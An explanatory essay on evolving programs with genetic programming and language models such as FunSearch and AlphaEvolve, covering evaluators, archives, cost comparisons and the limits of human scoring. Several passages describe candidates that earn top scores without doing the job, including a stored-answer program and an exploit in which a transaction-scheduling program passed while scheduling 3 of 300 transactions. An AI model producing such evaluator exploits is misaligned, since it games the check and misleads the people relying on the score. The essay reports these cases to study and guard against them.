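# Evolving software modules automatically and judging them without human review

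## How a program is evolved

Evolutionary search produces software without anyone writing it line by line. A computer makes many variants of a program, called candidates, runs each one, and scores how well it did. This score is the candidate's fitness. The computer then builds the next candidates from those with the best fitness. The software being developed, called the module, can be anything from one function to a whole code repository. After enough rounds, the best candidate may do the job well, even though nobody designed it and quite possibly nobody has read it.

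Genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary computation that deals with programs, settled on its basic loop around 1990. Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, set it out roughly like this:

1. Create a population of random programs.
2. Run every program and measure its fitness.
3. Pick parents at random, with better odds for fitter programs.
4. Make new programs by altering one parent or combining two.
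5. Go back to step 2, until a program is good enough or the time is up, and return the best one found.

One independent pass through all of this, from start to finish, is a run.

A program called the evaluator carries out step 2. It runs a candidate on a set of inputs (the "fitness cases"), checks the outputs and returns the fitness. To check the outputs, it needs an oracle, the software testers' term for whatever determines which outputs are correct. The oracle can be a list of known answers, an older program that already gets the answers right, or a property that every right answer must have, such as a sorted list being in order. Oracles are often hard to find. Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that without an automatic one, a human has to determine whether the observed behaviour is correct. A modest search, with 500 programs in each of 50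 generations, makes 25,000 candidates, too many for people to check by hand.

The evaluator also matters more than an ordinary test does. Poli and colleagues describe the fitness measure as the main, and often the only, way to specify what the user wants from the search. A requirement left out of the measure has no effect on which candidates survive.

Parents come from an archive, the stored set of earlier candidates. In classical genetic programming, the archive is the current population, which the next generation replaces. Other designs keep candidates from the whole run, and some choose which to keep by how different they are from the others as well as by score.

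McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, trace the idea of evolving programs to Alan Turing, who in 1950 compared the search for a learning machine to biological evolution. Changes to the machine corresponded to mutations, and the "judgment of the experimenter" corresponded to natural selection, since computed fitness came later. Cramer (1985) evolved a small program that multiplies. Cramer's first language represented programs as lists of statements, which caused trouble when two programs exchanged parts, so a second version nested the statements inside one another, giving every program the shape of a tree. McDermott and O'Reilly credit the founding of the modern field to John Koza, whose 1992 book combined the tree form with a standard way of exchanging branches and a large set of test problems.

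### Programs as trees

Programs are represented as trees so that they stay well-formed when changed at random. In the expression max(x + x, x + 3·y), the variables and the constant 3 are leaves, and the operations max, + and · are the branching points above them. Replacing any branch with another still gives a well-formed expression. The obvious alternative is to change the program's text at random, one character at a time. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) calls this very naive because the number of possible edits explodes. Most of these edits also produce text that does not run.

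Before a run, someone has to choose the leaves and operations that the search can use. Poli and colleagues give two conditions for that choice. The first is closure, which means that any branch can fill any slot, so all operations must accept and return the same type of value, and none may crash. Division is the operation that most often breaks this condition, and the common fix is a "protected" version that returns 1 whenever the divisor is 0. This is harmless inside the search, but the evolved formula can fail if someone later copies it into code that uses normal division. The second condition is sufficiency, which means that the chosen parts can express a solution. With x, a few constants and the four arithmetic operations, no finite tree equals the exponential function, so the search can only approximate it.

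In 2008, Poli and colleagues noted that genetic programming typically evolves expressions in small languages made for the problem, rather than programs in the languages people use for software development.

### One generation, step by step

The first population is generated randomly, but in a way that keeps it varied. A common method grows half of the trees until every leaf is at the same depth, lets branches in the other half stop early at different depths, and repeats this for a range of maximum depths. Nearly all of these programs are very poor, but that does not matter much because some are better than others.

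The program then selects parents through small tournaments. In each one, it draws a few candidates at random, compares their fitness and makes the fittest a parent. The size of the lead doesn't affect the result, so one extraordinary candidate cannot fill the whole next generation with its children, and the population stays varied for longer. But a candidate with a tiny lead also wins just as surely as one that is far ahead, even if that lead is an accident of measurement.

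Crossover makes a child from two parents. It picks a random point in a copy of each tree and replaces the branch below that point in the first tree with the branch from the second. At least half the nodes in a typical tree are leaves, so a uniform choice would mostly swap one leaf for another. Koza therefore suggested picking an operation 90% of the time and a leaf 10% of the time. Mutation uses a single parent and either replaces a random branch with a newly grown random one or changes a single node, such as a plus into a minus.

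Traditionally, crossover produces 90% or more of the children and mutation about 1%, and the rest are copies of fit parents. According to McDermott and O'Reilly, Koza kept mutation to a minimum partly to make it clear that the method was different from random search. Poli and colleagues report that an even mixture of crossover and mutation also appears to work well.

A run stops when a candidate meets a success condition or after a fixed number of generations. The limit is usually between ten and fifty because the early generations tend to be the productive ones. Most systems also cap the size of the trees, which otherwise grow by accumulating code that contributes little, an effect called bloat. *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (2021), a comparison of genetic programming with GitHub's code-writing assistant, mentions that evolved programs tend to have bloated code and uncommon solution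 strategies. These traits make them harder to read than a colleague's code.

### A worked example

Suppose the job is to evolve a formula that computes x² + x, and the evaluator uses four fitness cases: x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, with the right answers 0, 2, 6 and 12. Fitness is the total distance between a candidate's outputs and the right answers, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. Two candidates in the population are x·x and x + x.

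| x | Right answer | x·x | x + x | x + x·x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| Total error | | 6 | 8 | 0 |

Neither candidate is correct, but both are decent for a random population, so both have a fair chance of becoming parents. Crossover picks one of the two leaves in the first parent, x + x, and the multiplication at the top of the second parent, x·x. It then replaces the leaf with the entire second tree. The child is x + x·x, which has an error of 0, so the run ends.

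Luck plays a large part in this. Under Koza's rule the chance of picking a leaf in the first parent and the multiplication in the second is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. Other cuts through the same parents lead nowhere. Swapping a leaf for a leaf gives back x + x. Replacing the whole of x + x by a single leaf gives x, with an error of 14. If the parents change places, and x + x goes into x·x, the child is x·(x + x), with an error of 8. Crossover contains no knowledge of which combination is the good one. It produces all of them sooner or later, and the evaluator does the sorting. (Real runs are also much messier. Poli and colleagues work through a similar case, x² + x + 1, with a population of four, and they warn that a perfect answer after one generation is not typical.)

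A different candidate returns 0 when x is 0, 2 when x is 1, 6 when x is 2, 12 when x is 3, and 0 for any other x. It only stores the four answers and computes nothing, and its total error is also 0. At x = 4, the formula correctly gives 20 and this program gives 0, but x = 4 is not among the fitness cases. The two programs therefore get the same score, and whichever appears first is selected.

Banning "if" from the building blocks does not help. The formula x² + x + x·(x − 1)·(x − 2)·(x − 3) uses only arithmetic, and the product at the end is 0 at each of the four inputs, so its error is also 0. At x = 4, however, it gives 44, while x² + x gives 20. Multiplying the product by any nonzero constant gives another formula with zero error, so infinitely many wrong programs have the best possible fitness.

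Wrong programs can fit every example outside toy problems too. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022) includes a check on 200 list-manipulation tasks. For 65 of them, ordinary genetic programming found a program that met every example given. Of those 65 programs, 57 also passed 100 fresh examples made with a reference program for each task. The other 8, about one in eight, were wrong, and passing 100 more examples does not prove the 57 right. One simple precaution from *Iterative Genetic Improvement* is to collect all the programs that fit the examples and keep the smallest. In the toy example, that would favour x + x·x over both wrong programs. This is only a rule of thumb, because a short program can be wrong and the right one can be long.

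### New programs, better programs and repairs

People use the loop for three rather different jobs, which differ in where the search starts and in where the right answers come from.

Writing a new program is the hardest task. The search starts from random material, and the oracle is usually a set of input and output examples that somebody has to supply. *MTGP* (2023) reports that the literature regularly uses up to 200 examples per problem, and for that reason considers the classical method not yet mature enough for real software development. With fewer examples, the search can easily overfit, producing a program that does well on the cases it was measured on and worse on others, as with the stored answers above.

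Genetic improvement starts with working software and searches for a version that is better in some respect, often speed. Brownlee, Haraldsson and Woodward (2020), in *Genetic improvement*, quote Wolfgang Banzhaf's summary that it is just genetic programming, but starting with a nearly complete program. Petke, Haraldsson and colleagues (2018), in *Genetic Improvement of Software*, surveyed the core papers from 1995 to 2015 and found large gains in execution time, energy use and memory consumption, and a marked rise in research activity from 2012. The old version serves as the test oracle with almost no extra work, since both versions can be run on the same input and their results compared. However, any fault in the old version then counts as correct behaviour, so a candidate that happens to fix it scores lower.

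If a good starting program is added to a population of random trees, its descendants may take over within a few generations, leaving the population with little variety. The program may also be lost by chance before it has any descendants. The usual solution, according to Poli and colleagues, is to fill the entire first population with identical or slightly mutated copies of the starting program.

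Repair also starts from existing code, but that code contains a fault, so it cannot be the oracle for the behaviour that needs to change. Someone has to provide at least one test that the faulty program fails, plus others that it passes and should continue to pass. The search then looks for a candidate that passes them all. GenProg, an early repair system for C programs, worked this way.

### The language model as the source of variation

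Ordinary source code was hard to evolve because a small random edit can completely change what a program does, and a useful change often needs several edits that fit together. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) replaced random mutation with a language model trained on the changes that programmers had saved to code repositories, each with a short message about its purpose. They tested it on a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, into which they put up to five bugs: four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor. With all five present, classical mutation did not produce one working program in 100,000 trials, whereas the language model could repair all five in a single edit. In *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model*, Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly (2024) extended the use of a language model to the rest of the evolutionary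 loop. Their candidates are plain text instead of trees. To mutate one, the system sends the model a prompt containing the parent and checks the form of the reply, keeping the parent if the reply is malformed. The model's edits do not always change what a program computes. In their sample exchange, it turns (x0·x1) + (1 − 0) into (x0·x1) + 1, which is tidier but gives the same result. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) calls evolving code with language models "a particularly active application" of discovery with such models, and Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both use this approach. Scoring changed far less, and none of the code-evolving systems that Hemberg and colleagues reviewed in 2024 used a language model to evaluate the code.

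## Setting up the search with a language model

Most current systems for evolving code with a language model build on two from Google DeepMind. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented FunSearch, which evolves one short function in an otherwise fixed program. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to whole files of code.

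### What the user supplies

An AlphaEvolve user writes a description of the problem in ordinary language, a starting program and an evaluator. Google Cloud teaches the set-up with a small geometry problem, in which 26 circles must fit in a square with sides of length 1, without overlapping, and the sum of their radii should be as large as possible. The starting program puts one circle in the centre, eight in a ring around it and sixteen in a wider ring, and leaves the last one in a corner. It then grows each circle until it touches a neighbour or the border. The evaluator runs the program, checks that no circles overlap or stick out of the square, and returns the sum of the radii.

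Two comment lines in the starting program, EVOLVE-BLOCK-START and EVOLVE-BLOCK-END, enclose the code that the search may change. Everything outside them, including the evaluator and the overlap checks, stays as the user wrote it, so the model can't edit the scoring code. But a candidate can still satisfy the evaluator without doing the job, like the program that stored four answers instead of computing x² + x. Google Cloud's claim that the markers let the search improve the recipe "without gaming the metric" is therefore too strong.

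FunSearch usually keeps more of the program fixed. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write a skeleton for the routine parts and evolve only the function that makes the critical decision. One of their problems is packing items into bins as they arrive. The skeleton puts each item into the bin with the highest priority, and the search evolves the function that computes the priorities. The model then doesn't have to write code whose form is already clear, so it can't get that code wrong. However, the search can't find any solution that doesn't fit the skeleton.

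Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* gives some practical advice on the starting program:

- Tidy the code first, with clear names and short explanations, because the model has to read it.
- Keep the whole program to about 50 files and 4,000 to 5,000 lines.
- Check that the same program gets the same score every time.
- Don't start from a program that is already close to the best possible, since that leaves the search little room to improve.

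The service always maximises the score, so a user who wants to reduce delay has to submit the delay as a negative number. It also works better with scores that vary continuously than with pass or fail, which doesn't show whether a failing candidate is getting closer to passing.

How long the set-up takes depends on whether later adjustments are counted. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and typically needed no more than a few hours to prepare each one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes many months of adjusting the set-up to guide the search toward valid solutions. These accounts are compatible because a first specification can be quick to write, but some constraints only become clear when the first results arrive.

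### One iteration

Each iteration starts in the archive, from which the system draws a parent and a few other candidates to serve as inspiration.

It then builds the prompt, which contains the problem description, the parent, the other candidates, their scores and instructions about the format of the reply. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the task is to improve code that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier program with an average score of 0.513, the current one with 0.624, and a request for a new idea. The model's reply describes the current network as rather simple, adds three blocks of layers to it and changes the training method.

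The model usually replies with edits, each giving a passage to find, which must match the current code exactly, and its replacement. A small change to a long file therefore needs only a short reply. For short code, or when a fresh start makes more sense, the user can have the model rewrite the whole block. In FunSearch, the model always writes a whole function. The prompt shows two earlier versions, labelled v0 and v1 in order of score, followed by an empty v2 for the model to complete. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two examples worked better than one and that further examples added little.

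Showing the model several programs also replaces crossover. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) point out in *CodeEvolve* that swapping passages between two ordinary programs requires finding compatible places in both, which is very error-prone. In their system, the model reads the other programs and edits the parent to incorporate their ideas.

Next, the evaluator runs the new candidate within a time limit. FunSearch discards a candidate that crashes, takes too long or returns invalid output, while CodeEvolve gives it a fitness of zero and keeps the error log for later prompts. In the circle exercise, an arrangement with overlaps scores minus infinity, and the evaluator also returns a short explanation that the model receives in later iterations.

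Finally, the system stores the candidate and its scores in the archive. Many iterations run at the same time, so a slow evaluation doesn't leave the model idle.

The choice of model affects both cost and results. Novikov and colleagues combined a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally gave better suggestions. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost roughly 15 times less per token read and 30 times less per token written (tokens are the word fragments that models process). On a fairly easy problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still cost much less overall, and it beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. Using the strong model alone sometimes gave worse results than mixing in a cheaper one, perhaps because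 the weaker model's odd suggestions added variety.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved code | One function of up to 10–20 lines, in Python | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
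| Language model | Small, with no benefit from a larger one | Benefits from the strongest available |
| Content of the prompt | Earlier solutions only | Also background on the problem and feedback |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

The longer each evaluation takes, the fewer candidates a search can test. Evaluating a million candidates at 20 minutes each would take 38 years on one processor, or about three months on the 150 evaluators that FunSearch typically used. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on each candidate if the search needs only thousands of them. This allows tasks that FunSearch could not have handled, such as evolving code whose evaluation involves training a neural network.

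### Which candidates to keep

The simplest archive holds a single program. In a (1+1) loop, named for its one parent and one child, the model edits the current program, and the child replaces it if it scores higher. This takes a few lines of code, has almost no settings and uses every model call to edit the best program found so far. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent argument by Beck, Ogren and Kobren for a very similar method, which drops the archive and keeps sampling edits to the best verified solution.

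The (1+1) loop never accepts a candidate that scores lower than the incumbent, so it can miss better solutions that take several edits to reach. Suppose the incumbent places the circles in a regular grid and scores 2.50, and the model proposes an irregular arrangement that scores 2.40. The loop discards the new arrangement, even though ten more edits would have raised its score to 2.63.

Such a candidate has a better chance if the system divides the population into islands, which are groups that evolve separately. The irregular arrangement would lead on any island whose best program scores below 2.40. In FunSearch, every island begins with a copy of the starting program. Every four hours, the system empties the worse half of the islands, to end searches that are stuck, and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. CodeEvolve instead occasionally copies good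 programs to neighbouring islands, but never an island's best, so that the islands stay different.

Within an island, FunSearch groups programs whose scores match on every input, then favours the better groups by picking each with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's overall score and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1, a group that scores 12 comes up about 7 times as often as a group that scores 10. At T = 0.5, it comes up about 55 times as often. The temperature falls as the island fills up and then jumps back, so the search alternates between trying many programs and concentrating on the best ones. When CodeEvolve refines good programs, it picks them by rank alone, and the best program comes up twice as often as the second best, however large the difference in their scores.

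MAP-Elites is a more deliberate way to keep variety. The user chooses a few features, such as program length and running time, and the system divides the possible combinations into cells and keeps only the best program in each. A long, fast program therefore competes only with other long, fast programs, and the irregular arrangement survives if its code falls into a different cell from the grid's. The features are hard to choose. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples. Both are easy to measure, but two programs can differ in length and still use the same idea.

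AlphaEvolve's archive takes ideas from both islands and MAP-Elites, while CodeEvolve keeps a separate MAP-Elites archive on each island.

### Constructing an answer or searching for one

When the goal is a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of circles, the evolved program can either construct the object directly or search for it.

FunSearch evolves constructors, and its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists, each with n entries of 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The skeleton adds lists one at a time in order of priority and skips any that would break this rule, while the search evolves the priority function. For n = 8, this produced a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any known before, though only 4 of 140 runs found it. The evolved function is short enough to read. On a related problem, Romera-Paredes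 and colleagues noticed a symmetry in the evolved code, restricted the search to symmetric solutions and got a better result.

AlphaEvolve more often evolves programs that search. Each candidate program receives the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. Its fitness is the quality of what it finds. Georgiev and colleagues explain that a call to a language model takes far more computation than checking one arrangement of circles, but a single call can produce a program that checks millions of arrangements. The best early programs make large gains from a crude start, and later ones specialise in fine adjustments. Several programs may therefore contribute to the final object in sequence, and none of them would necessarily find it alone.

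Novikov and colleagues suspect that constructors suit highly symmetric objects, which short code can describe, and that search programs suit irregular ones. AlphaEvolve's most famous result came from a search program. AlphaEvolve started with a standard optimisation method, changed it through 15 mutations, and found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, which follows from a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969.

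The distinction also affects what the evaluator has to establish. If the user wants an arrangement of circles, the evaluator can check it completely, and nobody needs to trust the program that found it. If the user wants the program itself, say to assign jobs to computers in a data centre, it will have to handle jobs that the evaluator never tried. Georgiev and colleagues also tried an intermediate case, scoring a program on a range of problem sizes in the hope that it would work for every size. The score alone can't show that it does, and for one such program they used other AI systems to prove that it works for every size.

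### Whether the machinery earns its complexity

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's parts by removing them one at a time. On matrix multiplication, results got clearly worse without background in the prompt, without the stronger model, or when the search could change only one function. Results also got worse when the model received the same starting program every time instead of earlier candidates. The researchers repeated this last comparison on a second problem. It is good evidence for building on earlier candidates, but it doesn't show that islands and MAP-Elites are needed to do so.

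Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* with two very simple methods. Independent sampling repeatedly gives the model the same prompt and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, then for 20 more with a prompt that includes three of the earlier programs and their scores. It picks these three at random from the programs that ran without error, regardless of score. After ten rounds, it starts over.

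They compared independent and sequential sampling with ShinkaEvolve, an open system with islands, an archive and tens of settings, on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had also tackled. Each method had a budget of 20 dollars per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 4 of the 9 problems, and sequential sampling did so on 6. The simple methods can evaluate more programs in parallel, so they finished in one to three hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

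Changing the problem's formulation made more difference than changing the method. One of the nine problems asks for a function that gives the lowest possible bound in an inequality. The best bound before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3521. The original formulation built the function from four terms, but when Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. Restricting a problem made the results worse. When circles in the circle-packing problem could not have a radius above 0.1, all three methods stopped at the same sum of radii, 2.514, compared with about 2.636 for good solutions without the limit.

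The wording of the prompt also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same prompt hints made both simple methods perform worse, possibly because the hints address mistakes that ShinkaEvolve in particular tends to make. A comparison in which each system uses its own prompt may therefore reflect differences between the prompts rather than the systems.

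The pattern held for practical heuristics, where both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten hard optimisation tasks, with 50 programs per method. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that editing files may be less efficient than rewriting them, or that building each program on earlier ones can lead the search towards a poor approach.

ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem, so luck may account for some of the close results. It also kept a clear lead on one problem, scoring 0.8955 against 0.8795 for the better simple method. The budget of 20 dollars was also small. On a problem about how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found 593, while ShinkaEvolve found 402 and the simple methods 438 each. AlphaEvolve had more expert guidance and probably a much larger budget, so the gap doesn't show which of these advantages mattered, but it does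 show that a tie at 20 dollars doesn't have to mean that no better solution exists.

Elaborate systems also differ in how well they perform. Assumpção and colleagues compared CodeEvolve with ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, using equal budgets and the same model. CodeEvolve gave the best result on 6 of 9 problems. They attribute this to how its parts work together, since no single part was enough on its own.

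In October 2026, Oved and colleagues examined whether comparisons between evolution and independent sampling account fairly for the tokens each method uses. Researchers usually give both methods the same number of candidates, but an evolutionary prompt contains the parent and part of the archive, while the prompt for an independent sample needs only the task description. Across 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks, each evolved candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and each independent sample used about 4,000 to 6,000. Evolution therefore uses roughly six times as many tokens when both methods produce the same number of candidates.

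With equal tokens, evolution's lead over sampling was 5% or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and sampling did slightly better on one of those 12. The other three, with leads of 23 to 28%, all involved the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think the problem suits evolution because editing a good arrangement keeps improving it for a long time.

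Counting tokens explains less of this than the title of their paper suggests. After they removed invalid programs, evolution's average lead over sampling was 9% at equal numbers of candidates and 7% at equal tokens. Checking the winning programs for evaluator exploits mattered more, because without those exploits the lead was 2%. On a transaction-scheduling task, for example, one system seemed to beat sampling fivefold, but the evaluator had accepted a program that scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions.

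These figures may also understate evolution's advantage. By the end of the comparison, more samples were bringing little improvement, while the evolutionary runs were still getting better, so larger budgets would probably have widened the gap. The size of the lead also depends on the model. The main experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average lead on three of the tasks was 30%, and on one of them, planning data transfers, it rose from almost nothing to between 53 and 59%. These models and the ones that Gideoni and colleagues used all date from 2025, so it is hard to say how the methods would compare with the much stronger models of late 2026.

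It seems sensible to start with independent samples, which are cheap and show how hard the problem is. If editing the best module so far then gives better results for the same money, evolution is worth paying for. Islands or a larger archive can wait until that simple loop stops finding improvements. Time spent on formulating the problem may well improve results more than any of these.

### The systems available in late 2026

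AlphaEvolve has been generally available on Google Cloud since 9 July 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google provides the language models, the archive and the software that builds the prompts, and the customer designs and runs the evaluator. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, report that the retailer Coolblue improved its demand forecasts in 200 iterations and the payments company Klarna explored nearly 6,000 candidates over three weeks. The service generates 100 candidates by default and allows up to 100,000.

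The default model changed three times between the end of June and the end of October 2026, most recently to Gemini 4 Argon. Anyone who wants to compare new runs with old ones should therefore specify the model explicitly.

OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve are open source, so users can inspect and change how they select parents. Gideoni and colleagues found that OpenEvolve often crashed with Gemini models and completed only six of the study's nine problems with OpenAI's models. Users of these systems still have to write the evaluator themselves.

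## Why people cannot score every candidate

People could judge the candidates instead of an evaluator, but most searches produce far too many. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM Research, 2026) compared three evolutionary systems on five tasks. Each system had 40 runs of 200 iterations per task, or 8,000 candidates. If a person took ten minutes to read and score each one, a single system on a single task would take about 1,333 hours, or 33 weeks of full-time work. Scoring all 120,000 candidates in the comparison would take roughly ten working years.

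Ten minutes is also optimistic. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, an AlphaEvolve search can produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long.

Hiring more readers has limited benefit because the search cannot choose the next parents until the candidates have been scored. If a run makes one candidate at a time and each takes ten minutes to read, 200 iterations would add 33 hours of waiting, however many readers there are. At the same pace, one person reading day and night throughout Klarna's three-week search would have finished about half of its nearly 6,000 candidates.

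### When people did supply the fitness

Some searches rely on human judgment, mostly in fields where nobody can write down what makes a result good. This approach, interactive evolution, goes back to a 1986 program by the biologist Richard Dawkins that bred insect-like drawings. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveys about 250 papers on it, covering uses from music to fitting hearing aids. In one drawing program, the user picks the best ones from 20 images, and the program breeds the next 20 from those.

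Having people score candidates can work well. In one experiment, people adjusted the lights around a computer-generated figure to create a particular impression. Evolution helped those with little or no experience of lighting design but made no significant difference to experienced designers, who already knew how to get the effect they wanted.

The main limit is fatigue, which Takagi calls the biggest remaining problem. People can usually manage 10 or 20 generations at most, and the population can be no larger than what fits on a screen or in the user's memory. Scoring 20 images in each of 20 generations takes 400 judgments, a twentieth of the 8,000 in the IBM example.

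For pictures, 400 may be enough, because the user would accept any of the many images that look about right. Software often needs a more precise search, since a scheduling program that saves 1% more computing time may be well worth having even if no reader could tell it from its parent. Comparing programs is also more like comparing sounds than pictures. A user can compare 20 pictures at a glance but has to play sounds one at a time and remember them, which is more tiring.

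Human ratings are also inconsistent. People tend to rate a candidate relative to the others in its generation, so a 4 out of 5 early in the search may not mean the same as a 4 near the end. Simulations based on measured human inconsistency suggest that evolution tolerates it quite well. Fine scales strain people unnecessarily, because nobody can reliably tell a 62 from a 63 out of 100. Scales with five or seven levels made the work significantly less tiring. They also slow the search, but in the simulations the slowdown appeared only after several tens or hundreds of generations, when a human judge would already have stopped. A long search for better software could well run for that many generations.

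### Learning what the user wants

A program that learned the user's preferences could score most of the candidates itself. One system in Takagi's survey predicted the ratings of 200 candidates from their similarity to those the user had already rated, then showed only the best 10. Similarity is hard to measure, however. A simple measure gives every feature of a face the same weight, although the mouth affects the impression much more than the hair does. Another system arranged candidates in order of predicted rating to make them easier to compare. Its predictions did well in simulation, but a test with people found no significant reduction in fatigue.

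Quiroz, Louis and colleagues later reduced the number of judgments further. In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, they asked the user only to pick a favourite from a small selection, once every few generations. This took a tenth as many evaluations as a standard interactive search with a small population. The same tenfold reduction in the IBM example would still leave 133 hours of reading.

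Users' preferences also changed easily during the interaction in *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation* (Suga, Ogata and Sugano, 2008), where users rated a few representative candidates and the machine estimated ratings for the rest. A model trained on early ratings may therefore favor candidates the user no longer wants. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) adds that users lose immediate control when a learned model makes selections in between theirs, and that the model may follow their latest choices too closely or not closely enough.

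Another option is to give people less to look through. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) restricts the search to one class of images, such as faces or shoes, in the hope that users will find something they like sooner. This requires knowing in advance roughly what a good result looks like.

Most of this research is about images, sounds and other things people can judge by looking or listening, so I expect it to transfer poorly to code.

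### Why even one candidate is hard to read

One reason is bloat, which is code that has no effect on the result. In x + x·x + 0·(x − 7), the last term is obviously useless. In a 1,000-line program, the equivalent might be a backup method that runs only under a condition that never occurs. A reader has to understand both the method and the condition before ignoring them.

Comparing a candidate with its parent doesn't always make it easier to judge. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 iterations each, across four evolutionary systems. About two-thirds of the edits made more than one kind of change, such as adjusting constants while also refining the method, so a better score doesn't show which change helped. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage,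 which look new to anyone who compares only parent and child.

Even the purpose of an edit can be open to interpretation. Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort the edits into nine types, and a person independently labelled 200 of them as a check. The two chose exactly the same labels for 74.5% of the 200, which is respectable agreement, but they disagreed about at least part of what the edit did in the rest.

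Some properties of a program only become visible when it runs. In one search on the Heilbronn problem, the best of 100 iterations scored 0.521. The researchers then used an automatic method to tune the numerical constants in an earlier program from the same run, without changing its algorithm. That program scored 0.886, which hardly anyone could have predicted from reading the code.

The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* mostly judged progress from charts of the score, the mathematical objects the programs produced and pictures of those objects, rather than from the code. This is much quicker, but it works best when the user wants the object itself. Someone looking at a picture of 26 well-packed circles learns little about how the program would handle 27.

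### What machine scoring costs

A machine can score candidates all night, but the processor time costs money. Georgiev and colleagues point out that if every evaluation has the same time limit, the total processor time is proportional to the number of calls to the language model. At 1,000 seconds each, 8,000 candidates need about 2,200 processor-hours, which 100 processors could finish in a day. At 100 hours each, they would need 800,000 processor-hours.

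Evaluating a candidate can cost far more than writing it, as when the module is a scaffold, the code around a language model that decides how to call the model and which tools to give it. Gideoni and colleagues put the typical cost of evaluating one scaffold at 1 to 10 dollars. In their experiments, each scaffold answered 30 competition problems three times and could call the model up to ten times per answer, so scoring one scaffold could take 900 calls. Designing the scaffold cost almost nothing in comparison. At these prices, scoring 8,000 scaffolds once each would cost between 8,000 and 80,000 dollars.

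Evaluation can take even more resources when it requires simulations or specialised hardware. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used AlphaEvolve to improve code for its supercomputer Frontier. According to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, the candidates ran on Frontier itself. Novikov and colleagues consider a task outside AlphaEvolve's scope if someone must carry out an experiment by hand for each evaluation.

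### The evaluation cascade

Most candidates are not worth a test that takes a lot of time or computation. An evaluation cascade therefore runs a quick test on every candidate and longer tests only on the promising ones. In AlphaEvolve, the user can supply sets of tests of increasing difficulty, and a candidate has to do well enough on one set before it moves on to the next.

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends three stages:

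1. Check the code without running its main logic, for example for syntax errors and security violations.
2. Run it in isolation on tests of correctness, and record how many it passes.
3. Measure what the user wants to improve, such as speed or memory use.

A candidate that fails the first stage gets a huge penalty, such as minus one trillion, and skips the other two. The second stage gives partial credit.

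The first stage can also be a shorter version of the full test. Suppose a search produces 100 scaffolds, and a full evaluation with 300 answers costs 10 dollars. An evaluation with 90 answers then costs 3 dollars.

| Method | Short evaluations | Full evaluations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scoring of every candidate | None | 100 × $10 | $1,000 |
| Full scoring of the top fifth | 100 × $3 | 20 × $10 | $500 |

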